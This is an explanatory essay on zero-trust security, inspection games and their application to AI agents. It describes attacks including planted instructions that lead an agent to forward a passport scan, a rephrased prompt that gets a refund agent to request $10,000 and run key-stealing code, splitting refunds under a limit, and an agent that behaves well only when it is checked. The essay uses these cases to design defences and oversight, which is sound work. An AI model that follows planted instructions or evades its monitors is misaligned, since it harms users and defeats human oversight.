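A criteria-based algorithm that required all updates would have refused Nina altogether. The score lets her do part of her job with a slightly outdated laptop. But it also lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another, so the choice of threshold matters a lot. The thief misses it by the smallest possible margin and would get in if an administrator lowered it to 65 after complaints from staff.

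The algorithm can also judge each request alone or consider the subject's recent history. Judging each request alone is faster and requires less stored data, but an intruder on Nina's laptop can open one record after another, because each request looks like hers. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. An algorithm that uses history may send an alert when the number passes 100. They recommend using history where possible, but warn that constantly asking users to prove their identity again can make a system hard to use.

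Comparing requests with an account's history catches sudden changes better than slow ones. In the made-up example, the intruder scores the same 85 points as Nina until the account passes 100 records in a day. If Nina opens 30 records a day and the intruder copies another 40, the account stays under that threshold, and the intruder has 800 records after 20 working days.

Some of the evidence also comes from the device being checked, and that evidence isn't enough to verify the device's condition if the device controls what it reports. Malicious software on a laptop might report that the laptop is healthy. Google's engineers tried to reduce this problem by combining data from more than 15 sources and looking for contradictions. Each device also carried a digital certificate that identified it. If someone copied the certificate to another machine, the other details would not match, and the system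 would lower the level of access.

### What a zero-trust system still has to trust

An organisation that removes implicit trust elsewhere has to trust the policy engine and the policy administrator more, because no resource can connect to another without their approval. Rose and colleagues list subversion of this decision process among the threats to a zero-trust system. A human administrator who can edit the rules could give an accomplice access, or could shut out a whole department by mistake. An attacker who took over the policy administrator could open connections that the rules forbid.

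The proposed remedy is to configure and monitor these components carefully and to log every change so that it can be audited. This means a zero-trust system relies on something close to "trust, but verify" at its centre, because an audit happens after the change and examines people whom the organisation has already put in charge of the rules.

Because the system refuses requests by default, employees may be unable to work at all if an attack or a technical fault makes the policy engine unreachable. An organisation can lower this risk, but not remove it, by running copies of the engine in several places.

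Stolen credentials and dishonest insiders remain a threat because a valid account still gives access to whatever its owner is allowed to use. Zero trust should stop a thief with Nina's account from moving on to the payroll, but it may not stop him from reading personnel records, especially if he also has her laptop. Attackers will therefore look for the accounts with the most useful access. The organisation's rules and logs can help them find these accounts, so the information it collects under the seventh tenet also needs strong protection.

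Kindervag's report gives an example of the insider problem. Cynthia Whitehead, a branch manager at the staffing company Randstad, marked more than a dozen former employees as active again, recorded work they had not done and collected their wages, taking about $300,000 over three years. Kindervag blamed the habit of trusting insiders by default, but checks on her identity and computer would have found nothing wrong. Her job gave her access to both personnel records and payroll. Stricter least privilege might have helped, for example by letting her reactivate an employee but requiring someone else to approve the pay.

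Rose and colleagues also consider software agents, including AI, that help run the security system in place of human administrators. Such an agent may mistake harmless activity for an attack or miss a real one. Its identity may be easier to steal, because it may need only a digital key to prove who it is, while a person would need a password and a second proof. An attacker might also trick it into doing something the attacker has no permission to do, a danger that is much more familiar now that AI agents read emails and web pages. In 2020 they called it an open issue how such agents should prove their identity.

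### Evidence from organisations

In a 2020 NIST assessment, Rose and colleagues surveyed the available technology and concluded that it was not mature enough for widespread adoption. No vendor sold a complete system. Products often worked together only through an interface that one vendor controlled, and the other vendors had to update their products when it changed. Nobody had rigorously studied how employees behave in a zero-trust organisation, mainly because there were few large examples. There were also no measures yet for comparing the success of zero trust with that of older designs. Rose and colleagues expected a well-built system to improve security, but they based this on its design.

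They also expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and firewalls indefinitely. This makes adoption figures hard to interpret, because a company that has converted one application and another that has converted a thousand could both truthfully tell a survey that they use zero trust. An attacker may target the parts a company has not converted.

Later work at NIST addressed some of the doubts about the technology. For the draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), NIST engineers and outside companies built working systems from commercial products. The full guide, by Borchert, Howell and colleagues, lists employees of vendors such as Amazon Web Services among its authors. The project is good evidence that organisations can make the parts work together, but much weaker evidence of how many break-ins zero trust prevents, because that depends on what attackers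 do to organisations that use it.

The figures on BeyondCorp come from Google, which also sells zero-trust products. SecurityWeek, citing Google's own white paper, reported that the company used its levels of access for a workforce of about 61,000. That shows the approach can work at a very large company, though few others have as many engineers to maintain it. Osborn and colleagues reported that Google's device inventory had become more accurate than ever and that a larger share of devices had the latest security updates. Those improvements are useful, but they don't show how many attacks were prevented.

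Google's engineers also acknowledged difficulties. Typing errors and swapped parts corrupted the inventory, and employees lost access because the system had the wrong information about their machines. Exceptions to the rules piled up, so engineers gave each one an owner and an expiry date. It became harder to tell employees why the system had refused them, so Google had to build another tool to work out the reasons. These admissions are more convincing than the reported benefits because Google had little to gain by inventing problems.

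Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* claims that zero trust reduces risk and saves money in the long run. Forrester launched the idea and sells advice on it, so the claim needs independent support. A convincing study would compare the number of break-ins and the damage from each at similar organisations with and without zero trust. That would be difficult because organisations that adopt zero trust tend to replace old equipment at the same time, and many would rather not publish their break-ins.

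The argument based on the system's design is easier to assess than the vendors' claims. If the payroll server refuses the receptionist's account, an attacker who has stolen that account must steal another one or find a flaw in the checks to get in.

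## What sampled checks and a clean record can show

Inspectors and auditors rarely have time to check everything. The INF quotas allowed at most 20 short-notice visits a year, and a company that audits its zero-trust logs will probably read only some of the entries. People can use simple arithmetic to work out most of what they can learn from a sample, or from a long run of checks that find nothing.

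### The chance of finding a violation

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are bad, say, unauthorised payments. A reviewer picks 500 actions at random and recognises every bad one she sees. The chance that she catches at least one is one minus the chance that she misses all 10, which is easier to work out.

Call the total number of actions *N*, the number of bad ones *K* and the number she checks *n*. The first bad action escapes if it is among the *N* − *n* actions she leaves out, which has a probability of (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it does escape, *N* − 1 other actions remain, and she has left out *N* − *n* − 1 of those, so the next bad action escapes with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying the *K* fractions gives the chance that she misses everything, and the rest is the detection probability *p*, the chance that a scheme of checks finds a violation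 that has occurred:

*p* = 1 − (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *K* + 1)/(*N* − *K* + 1)

When *K* is small, all the fractions are close to 1 − *n*/*N*, so *p* is roughly 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. With ten bad payments, the reviewer's chance of finding at least one is roughly 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, so she is more likely to miss them all. If there is only one bad payment, her chance of finding it is *n*/*N*, which is 5 per cent.

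To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, she would have to check about 2,600 actions. To have the same chance of finding the single bad action, she would have to check 9,500. Sampling therefore works well for finding frequent faults but poorly for rare ones, however damaging they are.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) applies the same formula to stores of spent reactor fuel, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. The fuel sits in sealed casks, each holding more than enough plutonium for a weapon, so a state that wanted to divert some would need to break only one seal. To have an even chance of finding one broken seal among 100 casks, an inspector must check 50. At five minutes a seal, that takes more than four hours.

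Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the agent's reviewer recognises only 80 per cent of the bad actions she looks at, her chance of finding at least one of the ten falls from 40 to about 34 per cent. If she also wrongly flags one harmless action in a hundred, she will raise about five false alarms per sample. Samples contain half a bad action on average, so most of her alarms will be false.

A zero-trust system checks all 10,000 actions before they happen, so it avoids the problem of sampling, but it has a harder target. To prevent the harm, it has to stop all ten bad payments, whereas the reviewer needs to find only one to know that something is wrong and start a wider search. If each check recognises a bad action 80 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The system would still stop eight on average, but the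 reviewer would discover the bad payments only after the money had gone.

### What a run without failures shows

Now suppose the checks find nothing. Let *f* be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that any one trial fails, and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *f* is high, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any *f* that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest rate still in play solves

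(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. This means that an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record. It doesn't mean that the rate is 0.1 per cent, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that it is lower. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still produce ten failures in 10,000 actions, as many as in the sampling example. The reviewer who checks 500 actions and finds nothing wrong can say only that the rate is below about 0.6 per cent, so there could be nearly 60 bad actions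 in the month. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

A trial counts towards *n* only if someone checked its result. The traveller who took fifty trips without a wrong booking can put the rate of wrong bookings below about 6 per cent. She never checked what the company did with her passport data, so *n* is zero for that question and the rule gives no bound.

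The bound also applies only to the model and the tasks that produced the record. When a developer updates the model, *n* strictly goes back to zero. A user may reasonably expect the new version to behave much like the old one, but only because of what the developer changed, not because of the 3,000 trials. The user can start a new record with little effort by rerunning a sample of the old tasks on the new version, and 300 clean results would give a bound of 1 per cent.

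A change of tasks can invalidate the bound just as a change of model can. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 trials were calendar entries and 30 were payments. The bound for that mix is 0.1 per cent, but for payments alone it is 3/30, or 10 per cent. If the clean record leads the user to give the agent as many payments as calendar entries, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5 per cent without contradicting that record.

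### When violating does not pay

The rule of three suits faults that happen by accident, such as a misread date. But a party that decides whether to violate will take the checks into account. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore distinguish inspection from quality control, where no adversary is trying to get a faulty item through.

Let *G* be what the party gains from a violation that stays undetected, and *L* what it loses if someone catches it. Complying brings it neither. With detection probability *p*, it can expect (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* from violating. This is negative, so violating does not pay, when

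*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so any detection probability above 10 per cent is enough to deter a bad action. The reviewer with 500 checks has only a 5 per cent chance of catching a single bad action, so a party that committed one could expect a net gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. She would have to check more than 1,000 of the 10,000 actions to deter that party.

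Larger violations are easier to find but may also bring a larger gain. If each of ten bad actions brings in 1 and the total loss stays at 9, then *G* is 10 and the threshold rises to 10/19, or 53 per cent. The reviewer's 40 per cent chance of detection is too low, and the party can expect 2.4 from ten violations compared with 0.5 from one. If the penalty instead grows with the offence, so that *L* = 90 for ten violations, the threshold falls back to 10 per cent and the reviewer's sample easily deters them. A single small violation would still have an expected gain.

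*L* stands for what actually happens to the violator, which was Iklé's concern about arms control. A government that expects little more than a protest note may put *L* equal to *G*, which makes the threshold 50 per cent. Outsiders have to estimate both quantities. Only their ratio matters, which helps, but Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications people can estimate such values only very roughly or not at all.

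How long a violation lasts can matter as much as whether anyone finds it. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, the operator of a nuclear site gains more the longer a violation goes on. An annual stocktaking is certain to reveal it, and the inspectors can also make one visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Their best plan is to pick the date at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Even a well-timed violation then lasts five and a half months on average, and the operator will comply if the penalty outweighs five and a half months of gains. A visit that always came at mid-year would allow a six-month violation, so in this example randomizing the date shortens the violation by only about two weeks.

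### The inspection game

The threshold treats *p* as fixed, but inspectors also make choices. They have limited money and would rather not spend it on a party that is complying anyway. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, at first for arms control.

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In Dresher's game, the other side can count the inspections and so knows how many are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution that covers this game.

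The smallest case has two days and one inspection. The violator gains 1 if undetected and loses 1 if caught. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. A violation on the first day is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. A violator who waits has a 1/3 chance of seeing the inspection happen on the first day, which makes a violation on the second day safe and worth 1. Otherwise, an inspection on the second day is certain, so the violator complies and gets 0. Waiting is therefore also worth 1/3 on average, and timing gives the violator no advantage. If the inspector chose the first day with probability 1/2 instead, waiting would be worth 1/2.

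When each side makes a single decision, at the same time as the other, the game leads to a surprising result about penalties. Suppose the inspector loses 1 by visiting and 5 by missing a violation, and a visit always catches a violation in time to prevent the damage. The other party again has *G* = 1 and *L* = 9. It would comply if it were sure of a visit, making the visit a waste, and would violate if it were sure there would be none. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

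The inspected party is indifferent between complying and violating when the inspection rate is *G*/(*G* + *L*), or 10 per cent. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying away when the expected damage from staying away equals the cost of a visit. If *v* is the violation rate, this means 5 × *v* = 1, so *v* is 20 per cent. If the penalty rises so that *L* = 19, the inspection rate falls to 5 per cent, but the violation rate stays at 20 per cent because *L* does not affect the inspector's calculation.

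Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for a game between drivers and police. He accepted that drivers may slow down at first when fines go up. But the police then notice less speeding and patrol less, and speeding returns to its old level. He thought economists who expected higher fines to reduce crime had made a mistake he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat a thinking opponent like the weather, which doesn't change when people leave their umbrellas at home.

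Other economists disputed how far the result applies. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) describes two objections from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen: police normally announce a policy and stick to it, and people can often choose how much to violate, not just whether to. Under either assumption, penalties do affect crime. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered with two further models that gave his original result. Franckx's own analysis supports a narrower version of that result. If the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate and gets nothing from the fines, small changes in the penalty do not change the violation rate, but large ones can move both sides to a different equilibrium. He also showed that if an inspection costs more than catching even the worst violation is worth to the inspector, there will be no inspections and no compliance, whatever the fine.

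*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory inspection game in which fines did deter violations. But standard theory predicts that result for this game, so the experiment doesn't refute Tsebelis.

The outcome changes a great deal if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that the inspector can announce the probability of an inspection, while the other side, having promised to comply, can hardly threaten to break its word.

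In the made-up game, the inspector announces a rate slightly above 10 per cent. Violating no longer pays, so the other party complies. Raising the penalty still lowers the inspection rate, but now there are no violations left for the inspector to miss:

| | Penalty *L* | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspector's average cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both choose at the same time | 9 | 10% | 20% | 1 |
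| Both choose at the same time | 19 | 5% | 20% | 1 |
| Inspector commits in advance | 9 | just over 10% | 0% | about 0.1 |
| Inspector commits in advance | 19 | just over 5% | 0% | about 0.05 |

The inspector visits about as often as before and pays a tenth of the cost or less. The commitment is hard to keep, because once the other party complies, every visit finds nothing, and an inspector with a tight budget will be tempted to skip some. If the other party suspects this, the announcement is worthless. The usual suggestion is to replace the inspector's decision with a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds both sides can verify. A company could similarly have software select agent actions for review and give managers no way to cancel the selection.

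Commitment works less well with a fixed number of visits. In the version von Stengel analyses, the inspected party complies for as long as the inspector has visits left and violates once they run out. He suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of visits and use a public random draw, so that the inspected party can never wait for the last visit.

In their survey *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) also found that commitment applies naturally to inspection. They treat the inspector's task as an extension of a statistical test, in which someone decides from imperfect evidence whether a violation occurred. The test has to be extended because a violator can plan around it.

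### Whether a good record should loosen the checks

People who follow "trust, but verify" tend to inspect more lightly once a party has a good record, and they have sensible reasons. Inspections cost money and can damage goodwill, and time spent checking a party that has behaved well for years can't be spent on a newcomer. If the only danger is accidental failure, the rule of three also gives a reviewer a reason to check less as clean trials add up.

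The argument is weaker when the other party chooses whether to violate. A record shows only how that party behaved under the checks it faced at the time. Suppose a company with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9 has complied for years while inspectors had a 12 per cent chance of catching any violation. It may be honest, or it may have worked out that the expected loss from violating exceeded the expected gain, and its record would be the same either way. If the inspectors cut the detection probability to 5 per cent as a reward, a company that complied only because of the expected loss will start to violate.

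Lighter checks can partly make up for this because they give the company something to lose. If inspectors would return to heavy checks after a single violation, and the company's wish to avoid them raises *L* from 9 to 19, the threshold falls to 5 per cent and a detection probability of 6 per cent is enough. This depends on the company caring more about future inspections than about the immediate gain, which is least likely when the gain is large. After making 3,000 honest payments of 20 euros, the company may get a chance to steal 50,000. If that raises *G* to 100 while *L* stays at 19, the threshold rises to 84 per cent.

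In a zero-trust system, the record is one input to each new decision. In the made-up scoring example, Nina would fall just short of the threshold if she asked for a personnel file from an unknown laptop, even after ten years without a complaint, because the request could come from someone who has stolen her password. Similarly, an AI agent with a long clean record may have just read a planted instruction.

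A reviewer can sensibly combine the two approaches according to how much harm a failure would do. Where mistakes would be small and reversible, she can reasonably check a smaller share of actions as the record grows, provided the share stays random and the detection probability stays above the deterrence threshold. The share should stay above zero, because unchecked actions add nothing to the record. For a large payment or the deletion of a database, every request is worth checking, because even 3,000 clean trials leave room for a failure rate of one in a thousand.

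### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

These results depend on four assumptions:

- The selection is random. If the reviewer always reads the first 500 actions of the month and the bad payments come in the last week, her chance of finding one is zero instead of 40 per cent.
- The trials are independent. If an agent books the same flight on the same website 3,000 times, it has done little more than pass one test 3,000 times. If the trials fall into 100 groups that always succeed or fail together, *n* is really 100 and the bound is 3 per cent.
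- The violator cannot tell which cases the inspector will check. A party that can tell will behave well in those cases and violate in the others. Its record will then be perfect, and the true detection probability will be zero. A capable AI model may be able to recognise when someone is testing it.
- The penalty matters to the violator. A fine means little to a company that is about to close, and it is unclear what an AI model would count as a loss.

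## Zero trust applied to the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can pass every identity check and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a travel website tells a traveller's AI agent to forward her passport scan, and the agent does so. It sends the email from her own account, which she authorised it to use. A check at login would find the right agent with valid permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets an authorised program to act for them.

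Employees can misuse valid accounts too, as the Randstad branch manager did, but an agent's next step may depend on whatever text it has just read, and it can take hundreds of steps in one session. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announces a guide for companies, warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. The check therefore has to move from the login to each tool call. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this "action control". It governs what an agent may infer, which tools it may run and what it may do with them at the moment of action, whereas access control governs which data the agent may read.

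In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) apply the "assume breach" principle to the model itself. They require that an agent be unable to exceed the authority a person gave it, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. They examined four widely used tools for building agents. Three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no such limits by default. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, had some. None of the three is presented as a way to control permissions, however, and developers are plausibly expected to do this themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi also have an interest in finding gaps, because they work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents.

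### Identity, delegation and short-lived permission

If an agent logs in with the traveller's password, the airline's records won't show which purchases were hers and which were the agent's. She also can't shut the agent out without changing her password. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, as long as the records also show whom it is acting for.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They want access systems to tell agents from people, link each agent to a specific user, and record what it does. Much of the paper consists of questions for companies and researchers, including whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each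 task, how it can prove that it has the authority to do something, and how anyone can apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. NIST had already called agent identity an open issue in 2020, and these questions suggest that much of it was still unresolved. The initial project would cover only agents within organisations, not external agents from untrusted sources.

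OAuth, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues list, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that represents the permission. The traveller's token might allow this agent, acting for her, to make one payment of up to 400 euros to an airline before six o'clock today. The agent attaches the token to its tool call, and the policy enforcement point checks that the token is genuine and current and that the payment fits its terms.

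The token's short life limits what a thief can do with it. The issuer can also tie it to the agent's machine, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Dantuluri and Sundi built a small program, called a broker, that issues such tokens and checks every tool call outside the model. It withstood 11 direct attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As Dantuluri and Sundi had expected, a stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim machine's identity, so the scheme is only as strong as the system that identifies the machines.

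The paper also measured how much damage a compromised agent could do, using 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. The compromised agent could take all 8,100 actions when agents passed one broad token to each other, but only 1.5 on average when it had a token for its own task. The average was that low mostly because the simulated tasks were narrow. The more useful result is that the number of actions available to the agent depended on its task and would not grow as the company added more tools.

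An agent can still misuse a narrow token within its task. The traveller's agent could spend 400 euros on a flight to the wrong city. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocked the confused deputy attack they tried, but such a broker can stop an attack only when the token doesn't permit the harmful action.

The traveller may also be unable to say in advance what the agent will need. The airline's website might ask for a passport number, or the only morning flight might require a hotel the night before. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, lists this among the main difficulties. An agent chooses its tools as it learns more, so its plan is often incomplete when the user gives permission. A broad permission at the start would cover most surprises but give up least privilege, while a narrow one would require the agent to stop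 and ask for more.

Some systems in the survey fit the permissions to a plan. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the plan the agent proposes, and Progent requires approval before the rules become more permissive. Both approaches are more practical than asking the traveller to foresee everything, but if the agent writes its plan after reading a malicious page, the permissions may fit the attacker's plan just as well. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise one. For example, a company directory can supply the address of a report's intended recipient, but a sentence in a retrieved document can't authorise the agent to send the report to someone else.

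### When one agent delegates to another

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and they can pass on permissions that those agents should not have. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise some material and should not inherit the right to change it. If it does inherit that right, the final action may have little to do with what the person authorised, even if every agent in the chain has proved its identity. The usual proposal is to record the whole chain and narrow the permissions at each step. The paper cautions that this is an intuition shared by a small number of early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

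In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a chain of this kind with invented medical claims. A client program asks the patient's agent for a reimbursement. The patient's agent passes the claim to the hospital's agent, which passes it to the insurer's agent. The insurer's agent has to establish both that the message comes from the hospital's agent and that the patient's agent authorised this claim.

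For the first, the hospital's agent signs its message. For the second, the claim comes with a sealed record that fixes the maximum amount, beneficiary, treatment and action that the patient's agent allowed. The message and the record each carry a single-use number, so nobody can submit the same claim again.

The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including false senders, altered amounts and repeated claims. In the remaining case, the researchers widened the hospital agent's permissions to include approving reimbursements. The component that checks the chain accepted the change because it checked only that the right agents appeared in the right order. The test covered only that component, so it does not show that an outsider could have got the change through the whole system.

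A further experiment, in which the hospital's agent itself was dishonest, had a more worrying result. The agent raised the maximum from 120 to 9,000 euros and made a new seal, and the claim passed every check. This was possible because the agents used one shared secret key both to make seals and to check them, so a valid seal showed only that some holder of the key had made it.

A digital signature would solve this problem because it uses two keys. The patient's agent would sign with a private key that it never shares, and the others would check the signature with a public key, which can't be used to create signatures. Donno and colleagues also mention tokens that let an intermediary add restrictions but not remove them. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also uses a shared-key method, but avoids the problem because only the broker holds the key. Everyone then has to trust the broker, much as every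 resource in a zero-trust network depends on the policy engine.

Donno and colleagues repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. They note that these figures do not estimate the chance of detecting other attacks, and that 100 runs of the same attack provide little more evidence than a single run.

### The refund that fixed rules refuse

Google has published an open-source customer service agent to show how developers can apply zero trust. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an ordinary case, in which a customer asks to return an item. The agent reads the request, writes a short program to calculate the deduction for restocking, records the approved refund in a database and sends a confirmation.

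In the attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that reveals the server's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys for other services. The developer could add a rule to the model's standing instructions that it must never refund more than the value of the order. But a cleverly worded message might override that rule, and an updated model might respond to the rule differently.

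Google therefore puts the limits outside the model. The customer's message first reaches a gateway, which compares it with known attack patterns and may block it. If he rephrases the message to get past this check and persuades the model to agree, the model produces a tool call for a $10,000 refund. The gateway then checks the amount against a fixed transaction limit, regardless of why the model requested the refund, and blocks the call before it reaches the database.

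The malicious code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that has no network access, limits memory and processing, and stops any program still running after five seconds. Even if the model writes code to collect keys, that code cannot reach the host's secrets or the attacker's server as long as the isolation holds.

The agent signs every change to the database, and the database verifies the signature before accepting the change. If someone bypasses the agent and edits a $149 refund to $10,000, the record no longer matches its signature and a background audit raises an alert. The signature does not show that the refund was justified, because an agent fooled by a customer would sign the wrong refund with a valid key.

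The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but not how often attackers would get through. Fixed limits also don't stop fraud below the limit. A customer could claim $149 for an item he never sent back, and the evidence against him would have to come from the warehouse. Google's recommended version for production uses Google's own cloud services, so the company has a commercial interest in this design. Keeping the refund limit outside the model is still sound, because the wording of a request can't change how two numbers compare.

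Anthropic's guide, published in May 2026, offers a general framework, whereas Google's example is working code for one agent. The framework has three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, which correspond to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. It calls for cryptographic identities, permissions for each task and protection of the agent's memory against tampering. The tiers give a small company somewhere to start, but two companies can both say they follow the framework while having quite different protection. Anthropic sells such agents, and the announcement promotes one of its security products but gives no measurements of how much each tier reduces successful attacks.

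### Permitted steps that do harm together

A check on each tool call can approve every step of a harmful plan. The traveller's agent may need to read her passport scan to book a flight, and she may have allowed it to send emails. A gateway that checks each call separately would allow the agent to read the scan and then email it to a stranger. Similarly, a limit on single refunds would allow Google's attacker to get 68 separate refunds of $149, which come to $10,132.

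The policy engine therefore has to check the agent's history, as it did with the intruder on Nina's laptop. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps the history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. It can also set a budget, such as $500 in refunds per session. Someone still has to identify the harmful combinations beforehand, and there may be far more combinations than single actions.

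Another approach in the survey tracks the information instead of the agent's steps. The system labels the passport scan as for the airline only, and every copy and extract keeps the label. The email tool then blocks any attempt to send them to anyone else, whatever steps the agent took. This requires predicting less of the agent's behaviour, but it depends on accurate labels. If the agent copies the passport number into a new note and the label is lost, the email tool will send the note to anyone. A cautious system might instead label everything the agent writes after reading the scan, but that would also block an ordinary message to her hotel.

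Groups of agents make both approaches harder. One agent can read the passport scan while another sends the email, and each agent's history looks harmless. The policy engine needs their combined history, and it must also handle requests that arrive at the same moment. Suppose two refund agents share a budget with $500 left and each requests a refund of $400. If the engine checks both requests before recording either, both will pass and the company will pay $800. The safety result for Bounded Agents therefore assumes the system decides on requests one at a time.

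### A language model as the policy engine

Fixed rules can't cover situations nobody foresaw, so some researchers have used a language model to decide whether to grant access. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated battlefield network, where drones and other devices from allied countries request access to shared data. The requests came from simulated devices, not AI agents, but the results are relevant to any policy engine built on a language model.

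In their design, one AI agent acts as the policy engine and consults others. Three of these cover identity, digital certificates and threats, and a refusal by any it consults is final. If none refuses, the policy engine asks further agents about matters such as the device's condition and the user's permissions. Each agent gives a score and a confidence level. The policy engine then averages the scores, giving more weight to the more confident agents, and compares the result with a threshold.

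Roy and colleagues give an example with four agents, whose confidence is 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. All give a score of 1, so the average is also 1 and passes the threshold of 0.85. Suppose instead that the last agent, which checks permissions, sees a problem and gives a score of 0.4:

(0.95 × 1 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.95) = 0.83

The request fails. But if the same agent's reported confidence had been only 0.70, the average would have been 0.86 and the request would have passed. A small change in a language model's reported confidence can therefore determine whether a doubtful request goes through.

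On 160 invented requests, the system made the right decision 95 per cent of the time. According to the reported counts, it allowed three requests that it should have refused and refused five that it should have allowed. By those counts, 78 requests should have been refused and 82 allowed, but the researchers say they created 80 of each, so the exact error rates are uncertain. A set of fixed rules based on the same policies got all 160 right in under a millisecond each. The language model took about 46 seconds to refuse one request and 134 seconds to approve another.

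The comparison favours fixed rules, since the invented requests had clear defects such as a failed login check or outdated software. Roy and colleagues argue that language models would adapt better to new threats and spare administrators from writing every rule by hand. That may be true, but the comparison didn't test it, because the rules already covered the conditions in the requests.

They also argue that a compromised agent could never grant access alone, only block it. But all their agents run on the same language model with different instructions, so a text that misleads one may well mislead the others. It would be safer to let the language model add refusals but not override those made by the fixed rules. A misled model could then obstruct legitimate work or miss a problem, but it could not approve a $10,000 refund that the rules had refused.

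### Delay and approval fatigue

How much a check slows an agent down depends mostly on who or what makes the decision:

| Decision | Time for one tool call | Time for 100 tool calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broker by Dantuluri and Sundi | 2.6 microseconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| Full set of checks by Donno and colleagues | 5.1 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Person who needs 20 seconds to read a request (made up) | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
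| Language model by Roy and colleagues, approving a request | 134 seconds | 3.7 hours |

The two fastest figures come from small prototypes, and the one from Donno and colleagues excludes network time, so real systems will be slower. But a language model often takes a second or more to choose its next step, so even a 50-millisecond check would hardly be noticeable. Delay is therefore a weak argument against fixed rules, though it is a good argument against having a person or another language model check every call.

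Human approval also becomes less reliable when people see too many requests, because they start to approve them without reading. This is called approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks the traveller for approval 100 times, one request is harmful, and she has a 90 per cent chance of recognising it if she reads it. If she reads only one request in five, chosen at random, and approves the others, her chance of stopping the harmful one falls to 18 per cent. The records will show her approvals in the same way whether or not she read the requests.

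The obvious remedy is to ask the user less often. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that predict a user's choices from earlier ones, and others that let users set lasting rules to allow an action, refuse it or ask first. Such rules are convenient, and probably sensible for small, reversible actions. But a rule that always allows emails to a certain address brings back some implicit trust. If an attacker takes over that mailbox, the rule will let the agent send the traveller's documents to the attacker.

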